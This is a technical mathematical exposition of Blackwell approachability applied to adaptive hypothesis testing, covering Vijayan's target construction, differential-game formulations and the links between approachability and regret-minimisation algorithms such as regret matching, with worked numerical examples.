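Suppose a batch of 100 samples in the two-arm example has 50 from each arm, with 25 successes from A and 40 from B. The success frequencies are 0.5 and 0.8. The first coordinate is half of D(0.5‖0.6) plus half of D(0.8‖0.8), or 0.010. The second is half of D(0.5‖0.4) plus half of D(0.8‖0.2), or 0.426. The results from arm A favour neither hypothesis, and those from arm B strongly favour hypothesis 1.

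The answer in step 4 is the maximum-likelihood hypothesis, the one that gives the observed data the highest probability. The log-likelihood of the data under hypothesis i is −T(x̄(i) + h), where x̄(i) is the average of coordinate i and h depends on how varied the outcomes were but not on i. The hypothesis with the smallest x̄(i) therefore always has the highest likelihood.

Sanov's theorem turns a statement about coordinates into one about error probabilities when the samples are independent and come from one distribution. For large n, the probability that the frequencies of n such samples fall in a given set is roughly exp(−nD), where D is the smallest divergence of any frequencies in the set from the true distribution. Vijayan extended the bound to samples taken in batches whose allocations depend on earlier results.

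Take one complete record, a list of the frequencies in every batch. If hypothesis i is true, the probability of batch t's frequencies, given the earlier batches, is at most

exp(−(T/B) xₜ(i)).

This holds even though the experimenter chose wₜ adaptively, because the earlier batches determine it. Multiplying over the batches bounds the probability of the whole record by exp(−T x̄(i)). If B is fixed, the number of possible records grows only polynomially in T, so any set of records with x̄(i) at least R has total probability at most exp(−RT), up to a polynomial factor that doesn't affect the exponent.

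That factor can matter when the budget is limited. If 12 batches of 100 samples all come from one success-or-failure arm, there are 101¹² possible records. Allowing for all of them could reduce the guaranteed exponent by 0.046, a fifth of arm B's 0.2231. With 12 batches of 10,000, the reduction is less than 0.001. Because Blackwell's strategy works better with many batches and this bound works better with large ones, T grows first in Vijayan's guarantee, with B fixed, and B increases only afterward.

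### The second-smallest coordinate

Because the experimenter doesn't know which hypothesis is true, they should aim to make the second-smallest coordinate of the average payoff large, rather than a coordinate fixed in advance. Vijayan's key lemma shows that if the second-smallest coordinate is at least R for every possible record, the worst-case exponent is at least R.

To prove this, suppose hypothesis i is true but the experimenter names another hypothesis, j. Then x̄(j) is no larger than x̄(i), so x̄(i) is at least the second-smallest coordinate, which is at least R. Every record that leads to a mistake therefore has x̄(i) ≥ R. By the extended Sanov bound, the total probability of these records falls at least as fast as exp(−RT), whichever hypothesis i is true.

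For example, suppose the average payoff with three hypotheses is (0.05, 0.30, 0.41). The experimenter names hypothesis 1, which has the smallest coordinate. If hypothesis 2 is true instead, the data had a probability of at most exp(−0.30T), and if hypothesis 3 is true, at most exp(−0.41T). The second-smallest coordinate, 0.30, therefore determines how safe the answer is. The smallest coordinate doesn't affect this, and in a typical run it is close to zero because the data fit the true hypothesis.

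The target set is therefore

H = {x : the second-smallest coordinate of x is at least R}.

The experimenter wants the average payoff to reach H whatever nature does, since mistakes come from the rare records in which the data mislead.

Blackwell's strategy may only bring the average close to H, but this is enough. If the average ends at distance d from H, some point in H is within d of it in every coordinate, so the average's second-smallest coordinate is at least R − d. The earlier bound on d shrinks like 1/√B, so with enough batches the exponent can be as close to R as the experimenter likes.

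In the benchmark R_∞, nature moves first, because the allocation within each batch can depend on that batch's data. In a real experiment, the experimenter has to choose the allocation first. Vijayan proved that the order makes no difference in the limit of many small batches. In that limit, R_∞ is the largest R for which the experimenter can force the average to H, so the experimenter can aim at H without losing any of the optimal exponent.

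This game differs from the setting of the earlier theorem because the payoff is affine in the allocation but only convex in the data, and H is not convex. If R = 0.3, the points (0, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0, 0.3) are in H, but their midpoint (0.15, 0.15, 0.3) is not. The response condition is therefore not enough to show that H is approachable. The proof that Blackwell's strategy converges does not require the payoff to be affine in the data or the target set to be convex, so the experimenter can still use the strategy if H contains a B-set.

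### Two hypotheses and two arms

With two hypotheses, the second-smallest coordinate is the larger one, so H is the set of points with x₁ ≥ R or x₂ ≥ R. H isn't convex either, but it contains the half-plane (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≥ R, because the larger of two numbers is at least their average. The experimenter can aim at this half-plane instead.

Suppose every sample comes from arm B, and let q be the success rate in a batch. The payoff is x₁ = D(q‖0.8) and x₂ = D(q‖0.2). Averaging the two formulas gives

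(x₁ + x₂)/2 = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) − ½ log(0.8 × 0.2).

The last term is the same for both outcomes because the two success rates are mirror images. Rearranging gives

(x₁ + x₂)/2 = D(q‖0.5) + 0.2231.

A divergence is never negative, so the average of the coordinates is at least 0.2231 for any data, with equality only at q = 0.5.

| Success rate q | x₁ | x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
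| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.832 | 0.416 |
| 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.382 | 0.243 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 0.3 | 0.583 | 0.028 | 0.305 |
| 0.0 | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

Every batch lies in the half-plane (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≥ 0.2231, whatever the data, so the average over any number of batches does too, and the experimenter never has to correct it. The lemma then gives a worst-case exponent of at least 0.2231. Arm B is a suitable allocation under the half-space condition for the direction (−1, −1), which is the only direction that needs checking for a half-plane.

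Nature gains nothing by varying the success rate between batches. If the rate is 0.8 in half of the batches and 0.2 in the other half, the overall rate is 0.5, but the average payoff is (0.416, 0.416) instead of the (0.223, 0.223) that a constant rate of 0.5 gives. Under either hypothesis, the record with varying rates is much less likely than the one with a constant rate.

No other rule can guarantee more. Suppose nature sets the success rate of both arms to 0.5 in every batch. A sample from A then adds 0.0204 to both totals and a sample from B adds 0.2231, so neither average can exceed 0.2231 under any allocation. An equal split between the arms guarantees only 0.122, because at these success rates each sample from A adds about one-eleventh as much as the sample from B it replaces.

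The difference is already clear with small samples. The experimenter names the wrong hypothesis with a probability of about 0.1% after 21 samples from B, compared with 17% after 21 samples from A. The exponential formula gives exp(−0.2231 × 21) = 0.9% for B, which overstates the error by a factor of nine.

If the success rates aren't mirror images, equal weights are no longer the best choice. Suppose an arm has a success rate of 0.9 under hypothesis 1 and 0.5 under hypothesis 2. Its Chernoff information is 0.1124, and the maximum in the definition is at s = 0.458. Vijayan uses a general identity for weighted divergences, which in this case gives

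0.458x₁ + 0.542x₂ = D(q‖0.732) + 0.1124.

The weights are s and 1 − s, and 0.732 is the success rate midway between the two hypotheses. The larger coordinate is at least as large as any weighted average of the two coordinates, so the guaranteed exponent is 0.1124. With equal weights, the guarantee would be only 0.1116.

With three hypotheses, a single half-space of this kind is not enough. The half-space (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 ≥ R contains the point (3R, 0, 0), whose second-smallest coordinate is zero. Data at that point rule out hypothesis 1 but do not distinguish between the other two.

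## Building a reachable target for three or more hypotheses

With three or more hypotheses, the average payoff should end up in H, the set of points whose second-smallest coordinate is at least R. The experimenter can't apply Blackwell's strategy to H directly, but Vijayan showed how to build a smaller, reachable target inside it. The construction also determines how large R can be.

### Why the strategy fails on H

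H is a union of m regions, one for each hypothesis that might still fit the data. This union isn't convex, as the earlier midpoint example showed.

Blackwell's strategy also works on nonconvex B-sets, but H is not a B-set. In the earlier three-sensor example, the sensor at the event gives an alarm with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the first batch reads only sensor 1 and 30% of the readings are alarms, the payoff's coordinate for location 1 is D(0.3‖0.9) = 1.033, and its other two coordinates are both D(0.3‖0.1) = 0.154.

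If R = 0.445, one nearest point of H is (1.033, 0.445, 0.154). To move towards it, the experimenter needs an allocation that makes the next payoff's second coordinate at least 0.445 whatever the data are. No allocation does this, because data that match location 2 perfectly make that coordinate zero. The other nearest point, (1.033, 0.154, 0.445), has the same problem with location 3.

H can still be approachable if it contains a B-set. The experimenter can ask for evidence against locations 2 and 3 jointly, because readings from sensor 2 or sensor 3 can't match both locations.

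### What each arm guarantees

Give the hypotheses nonnegative weights β = (β₁, …, βₘ) that sum to one, and consider the weighted average of the payoff coordinates, β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ. If a whole batch goes to arm a and has outcome frequencies q, this average is

β₁D(q‖p₁ₐ) + … + βₘD(q‖pₘₐ) = D(q‖p*) + cₐ(β),

where

cₐ(β) = −log Σ p₁ₐ(y)^β₁ ⋯ pₘₐ(y)^βₘ,

the sum runs over the outcomes y, and p* is the distribution proportional to the product inside the sum. A divergence is never negative, so arm a guarantees a weighted average of at least cₐ(β). Nature can hold it to exactly that by producing the frequencies p*. For two hypotheses, this is the identity behind the earlier half-plane target.

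An allocation w guarantees the blend w(1)c₁(β) + … + w(K)c_K(β), which lies between two bounds:

- I(β), the smallest cₐ(β) of any arm, which holds however the experimenter allocates the samples
- L(β), the largest cₐ(β) of any arm, which the experimenter can secure by putting the whole batch on that arm

Each cₐ is a concave function of the weights. Their minimum, I, is therefore also concave, but L generally isn't.

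For the three sensors, cₐ(β) depends only on the weight b that β gives to location a:

c(b) = −log(0.1 × 9ᵇ + 0.9 × 9⁻ᵇ).

It is largest at b = 1/2, where it equals 0.511, and falls to 0.445 at b = 1/3 and b = 2/3 and to 0 at b = 0 and b = 1. With weights (0, 1/2, 1/2), for example, sensors 2 and 3 each guarantee 0.511 and sensor 1 guarantees 0.

### One more inequality for each deficient pair

Let S₀ be the set of points x with ⟨β, x⟩ ≥ I(β) for all weights β. S₀ is convex and contains every possible payoff, so the experimenter reaches it however they allocate samples. For the same reason, it is usually too large to fit inside H. For instance, S₀ contains the payoff (1.033, 0.154, 0.154).

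To fit inside H, a set must not contain any point with two coordinates below R. For hypotheses i and j, it is enough that some weighted average of xᵢ and xⱼ is at least R, as in the two-hypothesis test. If I(β) reaches R for some weights on i and j alone, S₀ already ensures this. Otherwise the pair is deficient. The experimenter then chooses weights γᵢⱼ on i and j and adds the inequality

⟨γᵢⱼ, x⟩ ≥ R.

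The new target S consists of the points of S₀ that satisfy the added inequality for every deficient pair. It is convex and lies inside H.

Adding inequalities can make the target unreachable, and the experimenter must also check their weighted averages, as in the earlier example of two 40% limits. Vijayan therefore raises I to R at each γᵢⱼ and takes the concave envelope, the smallest concave function that lies on or above all these values. The envelope I⁺(β) is the largest value of

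αR + (1 − α)I(β′)

over all ways of writing β as αγ + (1 − α)β′, where α is between 0 and 1, γ is a mixture of the chosen weights γᵢⱼ and β′ is any list of weights. S is exactly the set of points with ⟨β, x⟩ ≥ I⁺(β) for all β. If I⁺(β) ≤ L(β) everywhere, some arm guarantees each of these inequalities, so S satisfies the half-space condition and is a B-set.

### The largest R that works

The experimenter doesn't need to check every β. It is enough that L(γ) ≥ R for every mixture γ of the chosen weights. To see why, let a be the best arm for γ. Because cₐ is concave,

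L(β) ≥ cₐ(β) ≥ αcₐ(γ) + (1 − α)cₐ(β′) ≥ αR + (1 − α)I(β′).

This holds for every way of writing β, so L(β) is at least I⁺(β).

For a given R, let G(R) be the largest value the experimenter can get, by choosing the weights γᵢⱼ, for the minimum of L over all their mixtures. R is achievable by this method if R ≤ G(R). Increasing R can only add deficient pairs, and therefore mixtures, so G never rises as R increases. G changes only when another pair becomes deficient, which happens at most m(m − 1)/2 times. R_approach is the upper end of the range of R for which R ≤ G(R).

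In the sensor example, every pair is deficient for any R above zero, because the sensor at the third location can't help separate the other two. Equal weights on each pair give (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), and their mixtures are all the weights with no entry above 1/2. The largest entry of each mixture is between 1/3 and 1/2, so the sensor at that location guarantees at least c(1/3) = 0.445. The hardest mixture is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where all three sensors guarantee exactly 0.445.

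No other choice of the weights γᵢⱼ does better than 0.445. To exceed 0.445 at the chosen weights, both nonzero entries of each γᵢⱼ must be between 1/3 and 2/3, and the triangle formed by three such points always contains (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). So R_approach is 0.445, compared with 0.341 for the best static allocation. The target requires each pair of coordinates to sum to at least 0.890.

### Running the algorithm

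Vijayan's Algorithm 4 combines this target with Blackwell's strategy. The experimenter does the first two steps before taking any samples and repeats steps 3 to 7 for each batch:

1. For each pair of hypotheses, find the largest value of I on that pair. These are the values of R at which G can change.
2. Compute G on each interval between them, find R_approach, and store the weights γᵢⱼ that achieve it.
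3. Test whether the average payoff x̄ is in S. If it is, or if this is the first batch, choose any allocation and go to step 7.
4. Find π, the projection of x̄ onto S.
5. Divide π − x̄ by the sum of its entries. The result is the list of weights β.
6. Choose an allocation that guarantees at least I⁺(β). The arm with the largest cₐ(β) always does.
7. Take the batch, compute its divergence from each hypothesis and update the average.
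8. After the last batch, name the hypothesis with the smallest average coordinate.

Every payoff is in S₀, so the average is too, and step 3 only has to check the inequalities added for deficient pairs. Projecting the average onto the set defined by those inequalities never lowers a coordinate, so the projection is also in S₀. Step 4 is therefore a quadratic program with at most m(m − 1)/2 linear constraints.

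Here is a run with three sensors, starting from the batch described above. The distance is how far the smallest pair sum falls below 0.890, divided by √2.

| Batch | Sensor read | Share of alarms | Average payoff | Smallest pair sum | Distance from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | (1.033, 0.154, 0.154) | 0.307 | 0.412 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | (0.892, 0.232, 0.452) | 0.685 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.7 | (0.939, 0.206, 0.646) | 0.852 | 0.027 |
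| 4 | 2 | 0.9 | (1.143, 0.155, 0.924) | 1.078 | 0 |

After each of the first three batches, only locations 2 and 3 fall short, so β = (0, 1/2, 1/2) and the experimenter may read either sensor 2 or sensor 3. After batch 2 the average is already in H, because its second-smallest coordinate is 0.452, but it isn't yet in S. S is stricter than H so that the experimenter can reach it from any position.

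In this example, the sensor at the location with the smallest coordinate is always a valid choice in step 6. The target is symmetric in the three locations, so the projection raises the smallest coordinate at least as much as the others, and that location gets the largest weight. Blackwell's strategy can therefore follow the adaptive rule of Nitinawarat and colleagues, and R_approach equals the exponent they guaranteed for it.

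### How many batches the guarantee needs

Vijayan states an error of C/B for B batches and some constant C. As noted earlier, the proof supports only C/√B, because the bound of order 1/B is on the squared distance to the target. The guaranteed exponent is therefore

R_approach − C/√B.

This error can be large. With three sensors, each payoff coordinate is between 0 and log 10 = 2.303, so two payoffs are at most 3.99 apart and C can be 3.99. With 100 batches, the guaranteed exponent is 0.445 − 0.399 = 0.046. Guaranteeing 0.405 takes 10,000 batches. The guaranteed exponent still approaches R_approach as B grows, and ordinary data will usually bring the average to the target much sooner.

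### Comparison with static allocations

R_approach is never smaller than the best static exponent. Suppose a static allocation w has exponent r. For each pair of hypotheses, let γᵢⱼ be the weights that maximize w's guarantee. The formula for static exponents implies that this guarantee is at least r at every γᵢⱼ. The guarantee is concave in the weights, so it is also at least r at every mixture of the γᵢⱼ. L is at least the guarantee of any fixed allocation, so L ≥ r at every mixture. Therefore r ≤ G(r), and R_approach is at least r. If some pairs aren't deficient, the same argument holds with fewer mixtures to check.

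The adaptive rule can do better than a static allocation because L uses the best arm for each mixture, while a static allocation has to use the same shares for all of them. But the best static allocation is sometimes already optimal, as it is with two hypotheses, so Vijayan's description of the algorithm as uniformly better than static strategies is too strong if it means strictly better.

Vijayan's first numerical example has three hypotheses and three success-or-failure arms with these success rates:

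| Hypothesis | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Arm 2 has the same success rate under hypotheses 1 and 3, so sampling it doesn't help distinguish them. Sampling arm 3 distinguishes them well but is poor for distinguishing hypothesis 1 from hypothesis 2. The best static allocation therefore divides the samples almost equally between arms 2 and 3, and about half the samples contribute little or nothing to each of these comparisons.

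The table below gives the exponents for this example and a second one, along with the sample sizes at which exp(−RT) falls to one in a million.

| Benchmark | First example: exponent | Samples | Second example: exponent | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best static allocation | 0.07814 | 177 | 0.007003 | 1,973 |
| R_approach | about 0.121 | 114 | 0.0073001 | 1,893 |
| Optimum, R_∞ | 0.1234 | 112 | 0.0073001 | 1,893 |

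Vijayan doesn't list R_approach for the first example, but the condition R ≤ G(R) gives about 0.121. The best choices of γᵢⱼ are roughly (0.31, 0.69, 0), (0.38, 0, 0.62) and (0, 0.69, 0.31). Some of their mixtures, such as (0.35, 0.29, 0.36), give all three hypotheses substantial weight. At such mixtures, neither arm 2 nor arm 3 guarantees more than about 0.12. The method's exponent is 98% of the optimal one and 55% higher than the static one.

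In the second example, R_approach equals the optimum to the precision of the calculation, and the static exponent is 4% lower. The gap arises because a static rule must set aside samples for arm 3 in advance, even though in many runs the data make them unnecessary. The adaptive rule can use those samples for the comparison still in doubt. If arm 3 contributed nothing to the hardest comparison, giving it a static share of 4.1% would account for the whole gap.

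### The optimum as a differential game

To compute the optimum, Vijayan lets the batches become so short that the experiment runs in continuous time from 0 to 1. The players then choose their moves at every instant, which makes it a differential game. The state x(t) holds the evidence so far, and each coordinate grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Σ w(a) D(qₐ‖pᵢₐ),

where the sum runs over the arms. At time 1, the experimenter wants the second-smallest coordinate of x to be large and nature wants it to be small.

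Let V(x, t) be the final value that the experimenter can guarantee from state x at time t. The optimal exponent R_∞ is V(0, 0), the value at the start. V satisfies a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, the standard type of partial differential equation for such games:

∂V/∂t + L(∇V) = 0, with V(x, 1) equal to the second-smallest coordinate of x.

The gradient ∇V measures how much a little more evidence against each hypothesis would improve the final result. Vijayan notes in his 2026 talk that its entries are nonnegative and sum to one, so it is a list of weights like β. Sampling the best arm for these weights over a short interval can raise the guaranteed result by at least L(∇V) times the interval's length. L is therefore central to both the optimum and the Blackwell target.

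The order of moves in the game does not matter when batches are small. This is because Nature can choose the worst frequencies for each arm separately in advance, and they remain the worst whichever arm the experimenter chooses.

With two hypotheses, the final value is the larger coordinate, which is a convex function, so a known formula solves the equation. The solution is the largest value of L, which is the largest Chernoff information of any arm, as Hayashi found. With three or more hypotheses, the final value is the second-smallest coordinate, which is neither convex nor concave, so the formula no longer applies and the experimenter must solve the equation numerically.

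### Grid methods and their cost

Vijayan derived the grid-based optimal action policy, or GOAP, from the second grid method. GOAP works backwards from time 1 over a grid of possible states and stores the best arm for each. During the experiment, the experimenter finds the grid point nearest to the current state, gives the next batch to the arm stored there, and updates the state.

GOAP's exponent is at least R_∞ − C/√B for some constant C, but the proof requires a grid spacing of order 1/B². With 100 batches and three hypotheses, this means up to about 10¹² grid points for a single time step. Almost all the computation goes into building the table, and looking up an arm is fast.

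| Method | Guaranteed exponent | Worst-case computing, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed optimal tracking (Komiyama and colleagues) | R_∞ in the limit of many batches | exponential in BK |
| GOAP | R_∞ − C/√B | KB^(m²+2m) |
| Algorithm 4 | R_approach − C/√B | m²B^m |

With three hypotheses, doubling B multiplies the bound on computation by 8 for Algorithm 4 and by about 33,000 for GOAP. Algorithm 4 therefore needs much less computation, but it may leave a gap in the exponent. Its bound is still exponential in the number of hypotheses, because finding R_approach is a nonconvex problem that requires a nested search.

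Vijayan suggests global search methods such as differential evolution and particle swarms, which are often fast but may miss the best solution. The outer search chooses the weights γᵢⱼ. Any choice gives a valid guarantee, so missing the best weights can only lower it. The inner search looks for the mixture with the smallest L, and missing that mixture can make R look achievable when it is not. The experimenter should therefore check the final weights on a fine grid of mixtures, which is easy with three hypotheses because the mixtures fill at most a triangle.

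### A geometric description of the optimum

The differential game has a scaling property. If only half of the time remains, the rest of the game is a half-size copy of the full game, so V(x, 1/2) is half of V(2x, 0). In the 2026 workshop paper *On the Game-Theoretic Nature of Optimality in Active Hypothesis Testing*, Vijayan uses this property to remove time from the equation. In the accompanying talk, Vijayan identifies the result as a Clairaut equation,

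V(x) = ⟨∇V(x), x⟩ − H(∇V(x)),

where the function H, not to be confused with the target set, equals L for lists of weights.

At a point where V is zero, the equation becomes ⟨β, x⟩ = L(β) with β = ∇V(x). The gradient is perpendicular to the surface V = 0, so this is also the equation of the surface's tangent plane at x. Choosing the best arm for β guarantees that the next payoff is on or beyond this plane, as Blackwell's condition requires. The surface is therefore the boundary of an approachable set. Adding the same constant to every coordinate of x adds that constant to V, so this surface determines the whole solution.

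The connection suggests why Algorithm 4 can fall short. Its target S has to be convex, and the inequality for a deficient pair uses the same R even where the best arm guarantees more. The surface from the Clairaut equation uses the full value of L at each point and can bend inwards. Vijayan presents this as a basis for more efficient algorithms, but the talk doesn't give such an algorithm. Solving the equation isn't enough to guarantee an exponent R, because the approachable set must also lie inside the original target.

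### Bounds without solving the equation

In *PDE based Bounds on Optimal Exponents in Active Simple Hypothesis Testing*, Mandal and Vijayan derive upper and lower bounds on R_∞ by replacing parts of the equation with simpler ones. They rely on the comparison principle, under which the solution is larger if the final value is larger for every state.

They write the second-smallest coordinate as the difference between two convex functions, the sum of the largest m − 1 coordinates and the sum of the largest m − 2. Replacing one of them with a linear function makes the final value convex or concave, so known formulas solve the equation. Optimising over the linear functions gives the tightest bounds of this type. A second family of bounds comes from adding the same convex function to both parts of the difference, which changes the bounds but not the final value.

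For the three sensors, the first pair of bounds is 0.445 and 0.511. These equal R_approach and the earlier limit R_upper, so the optimum could still be anywhere between them.

Mandal and Vijayan also simplify the other part of the equation by fixing one blend of arms for the whole experiment. This is a static allocation, so the best lower bound obtained this way is the static exponent. The corresponding upper bound may be more useful. They conjecture that their bounds improve on those of Komiyama and colleagues and on Vijayan's earlier ones, but they haven't proved it.

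It also remains open when R_approach is below R_∞ and how large the gap can be. In the first numerical example, the gap is only about 2%. One way to study the question is to compare R_approach with an upper bound from Vijayan's first paper. R_approach comes from choosing the weights γᵢⱼ first and then finding the worst mixture. The upper bound reverses the order, so the weights may depend on the mixture. If all pairs are deficient and the order makes no difference, the two numbers coincide and Algorithm 4 is optimal. But L isn't concave, so Sion's minimax theorem doesn't guarantee that the order is irrelevant. For the three sensors, the two orders give different values, 0.445 and 0.511.

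All these results assume a finite list of hypotheses, each of which gives the exact outcome distribution of every arm. If a sensor's true alarm rate is 0.8 instead of the listed 0.9, the calculated exponent no longer bounds the error probability. An experimenter who knows only a range for each rate could list a grid of possible values, but the number of hypotheses would grow quickly, and neighbouring grid points that call for different answers would be hard to tell apart. Vijayan expects that a continuous range of hypotheses would need a differential game with infinitely many coordinates, and leaves that case to future work.

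## Solving approachability with regret minimisation, and the reverse

Blackwell's strategy finds its direction by projecting the average payoff onto the target set. Algorithms from online learning, a branch of machine learning, can choose the direction in other ways. Blackwell's strategy can in turn solve the central problem of online learning, keeping regret small.

### Online learning and regret

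In online learning, a learner (a person or an algorithm) makes a decision in each round before finding out what it costs. Suppose the decision is an allocation wₜ among K arms, and the learner then sees the loss ℓₜ(k) of every arm k. The learner's own loss is ⟨wₜ, ℓₜ⟩, the average of the arms' losses weighted by their shares. The regret after T rounds is

Σ ⟨wₜ, ℓₜ⟩ − min over k of Σ ℓₜ(k),

where the sums run over the rounds. If the learner loses 44 in total and the three arms would have lost 40, 52 and 47, the regret is 4. A no-regret algorithm keeps the regret per round from staying above zero in the long run, whatever the losses are. This is a relative standard, so a learner whose arms are all bad can lose heavily without any regret.

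Online linear optimisation is the same problem with any closed, bounded, convex set of decisions in place of the allocations. Online convex optimisation also allows the loss to be any convex function of the decision. Online gradient descent is a standard algorithm for both. After each round, the learner moves the decision a small step in the direction that would have reduced the last loss fastest, and projects the result back onto the decision set if it falls outside. With suitable step sizes, the regret grows no faster than √T.

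### Regret matching

To treat regret as an approachability problem, let the payoff of a round be the list of regrets against each arm:

rₜ(k) = ⟨wₜ, ℓₜ⟩ − ℓₜ(k).

The target set is the nonpositive orthant, the set of points with no positive coordinate. If the average payoff approaches it, the learner does at least as well in the long run as any single arm. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013) uses the same payoff and target. The response condition holds because a learner who knew the losses could choose the arm with the lowest loss. The earlier coin-flip example, where exactly one of two arms has a loss in each round, is a case of this problem.

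Let R(k) be the total regret against arm k so far, and let R⁺(k) be R(k) if it is positive and zero otherwise. Projecting a point onto the orthant replaces its positive coordinates with zero, so Blackwell's direction is a multiple of R⁺. The support function is zero in this direction, and the half-space condition requires an allocation w such that, for all losses ℓ,

Σ R⁺(k)(⟨w, ℓ⟩ − ℓ(k)) ≤ 0.

If we write P for the sum of the positive regrets, the left side equals ⟨Pw − R⁺, ℓ⟩. The entries of Pw − R⁺ sum to zero. If any entry is positive, nature can put a loss on that arm alone and violate the inequality. So every entry must be zero, which leaves only one possible allocation:

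w(k) = R⁺(k)/P.

This rule is regret matching, which gives each arm a share proportional to its positive regret. According to *Conic Blackwell Algorithm* (2021), Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that the rule satisfies Blackwell's condition.

For example, if the total regrets are (3, 1, −2), the next allocation is (0.75, 0.25, 0). For any losses, the cross term in Blackwell's proof is proportional to

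3(⟨w, ℓ⟩ − ℓ(1)) + 1(⟨w, ℓ⟩ − ℓ(2)) = 4⟨w, ℓ⟩ − 3ℓ(1) − ℓ(2) = 0,

because 4w = (3, 1, 0). Suppose the losses turn out to be (1, 0, 0.5). The learner loses 0.75, the round's regrets are (−0.25, 0.75, 0.25), and 3 × (−0.25) + 0.75 is indeed zero. The total regrets become (2.75, 1.75, −1.75), and the next allocation is about (0.61, 0.39, 0). If no arm has positive regret, any allocation will do. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) uses equal shares in that case.

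If every loss is between 0 and 1, the squared length of a round's regret vector is at most K − 1. Since the cross term is zero, the squared length of R⁺ grows by at most this much per round, and the regret after T rounds is at most √((K − 1)T). With three arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 141, or 0.014 per round. The bound isn't the best possible for many arms. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* notes that the optimal regret grows like √(T log K), and that approachability algorithms can achieve it if they measure distance by the largest coordinate instead of straight-line length.

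A variant called regret matching plus resets negative totals to zero after every round. In the example, it would have stored (3, 1, 0) instead of (3, 1, −2), and the new totals would be (2.75, 1.75, 0.25). Arm 3 would get about 5% of the next round, whereas under the original rule it would get nothing until its total became positive. According to *Solving optimization problems with Blackwell approachability* (2022), the variant has the same theoretical rate but performs extremely well in practice in solving zero-sum games.

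Regret matching requires the losses of all the arms, including those allocated no share of the samples. An experimenter who samples one arm usually learns nothing about the others and has to estimate their losses. Hart and Mas-Colell published a modified rule for this situation in 2001. Errors in the estimates can increase regret. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) derives a bound in which an error of ε in the estimated regret per round can leave an average regret proportional to √ε.

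### Regret over any convex set

Regret matching compares the learner with K arms. In online linear optimisation, there may be infinitely many decisions to compare with, and a separate coordinate for each is impossible. Abernethy and colleagues need only one coordinate more than the decision has. If the learner chooses x and then sees the cost vector c, the payoff is

(⟨c, x⟩, −c).

Its inner product with (1, x′) is ⟨c, x⟩ − ⟨c, x′⟩, the regret against x′. The target set consists of all points whose inner product with (1, x′) is at most zero for every decision x′. The response condition again holds, because a learner who knew c could choose the x that minimises ⟨c, x⟩.

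The half-space step is also easy, because every nonzero direction that Blackwell's strategy produces here is a multiple of (1, x) for some decision x, and the learner chooses that x. The next payoff is then at right angles to the direction, as in regret matching. Abernethy and colleagues proved that the regret per round is at most 1 + ‖K‖ times the distance to the target, where ‖K‖ is the length of the longest vector in the decision set.

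*Conic-Lifting for Learning-rate-free Convex Optimization* (2026) traces the idea of adding a coordinate back to a 1954 paper by Blackwell on allocations, and extends the idea to unbounded convex decision sets.

### Letting a learner choose the direction

The reverse reduction starts from the distance formula behind α*, the enlargement that an unreachable target needs:

d(x, S) = max over u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of [⟨u, x⟩ − σ_S(u)].

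To prove it, take any point s in S. Since σ_S(u) ≥ ⟨u, s⟩, the expression in brackets is at most ⟨u, x − s⟩, which is at most ‖x − s‖. If x is outside S, both inequalities are equalities when s is the projection of x and u is the unit vector pointing from s to x. If x is in S, the best choice is u = 0. For the quarter-plane of limits and x = (4, 5), the best u is (0.6, 0.8), and the formula gives 6.4 − 1.4 = 5, as before.

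The experimenter can now give the choice of direction to an online learner. In each round:

1. The learner chooses a vector uₜ of length at most 1.
2. The experimenter picks an allocation that satisfies the half-space condition for uₜ.
3. After the payoff fₜ arrives, the learner receives the loss function gₜ(u) = σ_S(u) − ⟨u, fₜ⟩.

The half-space condition ensures that gₜ(uₜ) ≥ 0. For a fixed u, the losses over T rounds add up to −T[⟨u, f̄_T⟩ − σ_S(u)], so by the distance formula the lowest total that any fixed u achieves is −T·d(f̄_T, S). Therefore

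regret = Σ gₜ(uₜ) − min over u of Σ gₜ(u) ≥ T·d(f̄_T, S),

and the distance is at most the regret divided by T. Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T will bring the average payoff to the target set. Bernstein and Shimkin outlined this version of the reduction in an appendix, and Shimkin later developed it.

Online gradient descent updates uₜ without projecting onto S. If yₜ is the point of S furthest in the direction uₜ and ηₜ is the step size, the next vector is uₜ + ηₜ(fₜ − yₜ), shortened to length 1 if it is longer. For the quarter-plane, suppose uₜ = (0.6, 0.8) and the payoff is fₜ = (0.2, 1.5). The furthest point is the corner (1, 1), so fₜ − yₜ = (−0.8, 0.5). With ηₜ = 0.1, the next vector is (0.52, 0.85), which puts more weight on the second loss because it exceeded its limit.

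Gradient descent has a looser guarantee than Blackwell's strategy. Shimkin's bound for it is 4√2 times M/√T, where M is again the diameter of the payoff set, so the experimenter would need 32 times as many rounds to guarantee the same distance.

### Blackwell's strategy as a regret minimiser

Shimkin also showed that Blackwell's own strategy corresponds to follow the leader, the rule that always chooses the decision with the lowest total loss so far. For the losses gₜ, this decision is the u that attains the maximum in the distance formula. When the average payoff is outside S, u is the unit vector pointing from its projection onto S to the average payoff.

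Follow the leader can have very large regret, even when Blackwell's strategy works well. Suppose the payoffs are single numbers, the target is zero, and the payoffs are −1, 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on. Each payoff from the second onwards satisfies Blackwell's inequality, and the average after T rounds is only 1/T from the target. But the learner's direction always has the opposite sign to the next payoff, so the learner's loss is 2 per round, while the best fixed u has a total loss of −1. The regret per round is therefore close to 2. This shows that small regret isn't necessary for a small distance, although it is sufficient.

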